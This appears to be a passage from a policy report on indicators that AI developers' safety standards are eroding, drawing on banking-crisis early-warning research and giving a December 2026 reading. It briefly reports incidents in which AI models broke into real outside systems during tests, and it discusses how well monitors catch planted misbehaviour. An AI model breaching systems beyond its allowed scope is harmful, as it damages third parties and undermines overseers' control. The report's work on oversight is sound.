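The last row assumes that when one indicator detects erosion, the other also detects it 80% of the time, and that when one gives a false alarm, the other also gives one half the time. Many AI indicators are correlated like this. For example, a minor upgrade may shorten the testing window and lead evaluators to plan fewer tests, although nobody has lowered a standard. The AI Safety Index's finding on pause commitments and Zhu's count of weakened rules draw on the same documents, so they should count as one indicator.

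How often an alarm is correct also depends on how common erosion is, which nobody knows. A single indicator's alarms are correct 16% of the time if standards erode in 5% of quarters, and 78% of the time if they erode in half of all quarters.

Evaluators need to choose the rule for raising an alarm in advance. If seven independent indicators each have a 20% chance of a false alarm in any quarter, at least one will give an alarm in 79% of quarters even when safety standards haven't fallen. Without a fixed rule, a critic could therefore find support for an alarm in most quarters, and a developer could usually point to an indicator that looks fine.

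Combining different kinds of evidence worked well for predicting banking crises. Aldasoro and colleagues paired the debt service ratio, the share of income that goes on interest and repayments, with a measure of house prices. The number of false alarms for each correct warning fell by about half, while the share of crises caught stayed at roughly two thirds. The best pair of indicators for AI developers would similarly come from separate sources, such as an evaluator's log of testing time and a comparison of written rules.

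### Trends that change afterwards

An indicator may look more reliable in hindsight than it did at the time. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, recalculated the US credit gap, the difference between the credit-to-GDP ratio and its long-run trend, using only the data available at each date. Later revisions to the gap were about as large as the gap itself. The debt figures were hardly revised, but each new quarter of data changed the estimate of the trend.

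When real-time figures put the credit-to-GDP gap in the top tenth of its range, the final figures also put it there at most 40% of the time, whichever method Edge and Meisenzahl used to estimate the trend. Several methods gave false alarms between 2001 and 2003. If regulators had responded by raising capital requirements, banks might have needed up to $67 billion more capital in mid-2003, which would have slowed a recovering economy.

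In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) accept many criticisms of the gap but argue that other criticisms misunderstand its role, which is to guide regulators without replacing their judgement. Aldasoro and colleagues likewise treat a warning as the start of a closer investigation.

Estimating a trend would work even worse for AI, because there are so few data points. A trend line through METR's testing windows would have risen steeply after GPT-5 in August 2025, making the next window look like a collapse. Comparing each window with a fixed reference point, such as the EU code's 20 business days, avoids this problem.

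How reliable an alarm needs to be depends on what people will do about it. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013) recommends judging indicators by the decisions policymakers face, including whether a warning comes early enough and stays stable. If a response always costs the same, acting on an alarm that is right 47% of the time is worthwhile only if the harm prevented in a real case is more than about 2.1 times that cost. For an alarm that is right 75% of the time, the threshold is about 1.3 times. A single indicator is enough to justify asking a developer for its testing dates, which takes almost no effort, but delaying a release for a month is expensive and should require at least two.

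Some protection shouldn't wait for an alarm. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive cycle neutral countercyclical capital buffer* reports that more and more countries make banks hold some of this extra capital even when risks are neither high nor low. The AI equivalent would be a minimum testing window for every major new model, whatever the indicators show.

### What could prove the indicators right

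Lenders can check their warnings against many later defaults, but researchers on banking crises have far fewer cases to test against. In Aldasoro and colleagues' smaller comparison sample, 12 of the 19 crises were part of the financial crisis that began in 2007. Researchers testing warnings about AI have to use failures much smaller than the disasters they worry about.

One candidate is the number of serious incidents per generation of models. Both leading US developers had serious incidents in 2026, including one in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected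 them to the internet.

A raw count of these incidents is too simple a measure of carelessness. It would make Anthropic look four times as careless as OpenAI, but if the same mistake lay behind all four of Anthropic's incidents, they are closer to one failure than four. The incidents also happened during testing, so a developer that runs more tests has more chances for something to go wrong. Incidents per thousand test runs would be a fairer measure than incidents per model, and severity should be recorded separately.

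The breach at Hugging Face also exposes a gap in the indicators. Because the model was unreleased, a testing window or a system card would have given no warning, though the share of internal work that a developer monitors might have.

Better reporting creates another bias. In this invented example, a developer becomes safer but appears to get worse.

| | Older generation | Newer generation |
|---|---|---|
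| Actual incidents | 10 | 5 |
| Share the developer detects and reports | 30% | 80% |
| Reported incidents | 3 | 4 |

Reported incidents can rise while actual incidents fall if monitoring improves. If a developer first detects 30% of 10 incidents and later detects 80% of 5, its reported incidents rise from 3 to 4 even though actual incidents have halved. If the developer also plants misbehaviour in its systems and measures the share its monitors catch, outsiders can estimate actual incidents by dividing the reported number by that share (3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 and 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5). This works only if planted misbehaviour is about as easy to detect as the real kind and the developer reports everything it detects. The reporting laws in California and New York could also increase reported incidents, so a rise just after either takes effect may only reflect the law.

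A better test would compare models of the same age. Researchers could publish their alarm rule, apply it to each major model at release, and count the serious flaws that outsiders find in the next six months. If 40% of models with an alarm turned out to have a serious flaw, compared with 20% of the others, researchers would need about 80 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 major models a year, this would take at least eight years, and by then both models and tests would be very different. For now, the case for most of these indicators depends on whether they measure something that plausibly affects safety, not on a record of correct predictions.

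### A reading for December 2026

The table uses the evidence on each indicator to compare December 2026 with a year earlier. "Unknown" means that too little information is public to tell whether the indicator changed.

| Indicator | Reading | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written release rules | Looser | In six revisions from 2026, 117 of 162 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them | Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more commitments than they loosened |
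| Testing window | Unknown | The UK institute's window for Claude Opus fell from six weekdays to three in February | No published dates for the newest models |
| Share of planned tests finished | Unknown | Nobody publishes it | None of the data exist |
| Report lag | Mixed | OpenAI published Astra's system card on release day but added important explanations later | No complete series for other developers |
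| Holds | Tighter | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused general releases | Models may have become more dangerous |
| Evidence used to rule out thresholds | Mixed | Anthropic relied on a staff survey in February, but later had METR's results as well | Few comparable decisions |
| Access for external evaluators | Tighter | Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embedded assessors | Companies can redact reports and withdraw access |
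| Safety share of computing power | Unknown | OpenAI added costly monitoring | No developer publishes a total |
| Safety staff ratios | Unknown | No large developer gives a headcount | Automation makes headcounts less informative |

Two of the companies told the Future of Life Institute in survey answers in 2026 that the longest continuous access any external evaluator had before release was between two and three weeks. That is less than 20 business days, but it describes only the longest test, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

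A reasonable rule would be to raise an industry-wide alarm when two indicators from separate sources show looser standards at several developers. That threshold is not met in December 2026, because only the written rules are clearly looser. But four of the nine indicators are unknown, so the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that standards are holding.

Different patterns would justify different responses:

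| Pattern | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules looser, some practices tighter (December 2026) | Developers want more freedom than they currently use | Ask them to write their current practices into their frameworks, and to publish testing dates |
| Testing shorter, written rules unchanged | Hurry, smaller upgrades or faster tools | Compare how many planted flaws the old and new tests catch |
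| Rules and testing both looser at one developer | Probable erosion | An outside review before its next major release |
| Rules and testing both looser at several developers after a rival's release | Competition is a likely cause | A shared or legal minimum, so that no company has to slow down alone |
| Average standard lower, each developer unchanged | Customers are moving to less careful developers | A minimum that covers every developer |
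| Most indicators tighter | More caution, or more dangerous models | Compare the safeguards with the models' risk before relaxing scrutiny |

The present pattern warrants responses that require little effort, such as writing holds and embedded assessors into safety frameworks. Both are voluntary, and a company under pressure could stop using them without breaking its own rules. Including them in a framework would at least make it easier to notice if a company abandoned them.

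The most useful missing data are the testing dates for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. These models are much more capable than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR had 9 weekdays to test. If evaluators had less time than that with the newer models, and there is no evidence that faster tools made up for the difference, testing time would count as looser and that should trigger the alarm.
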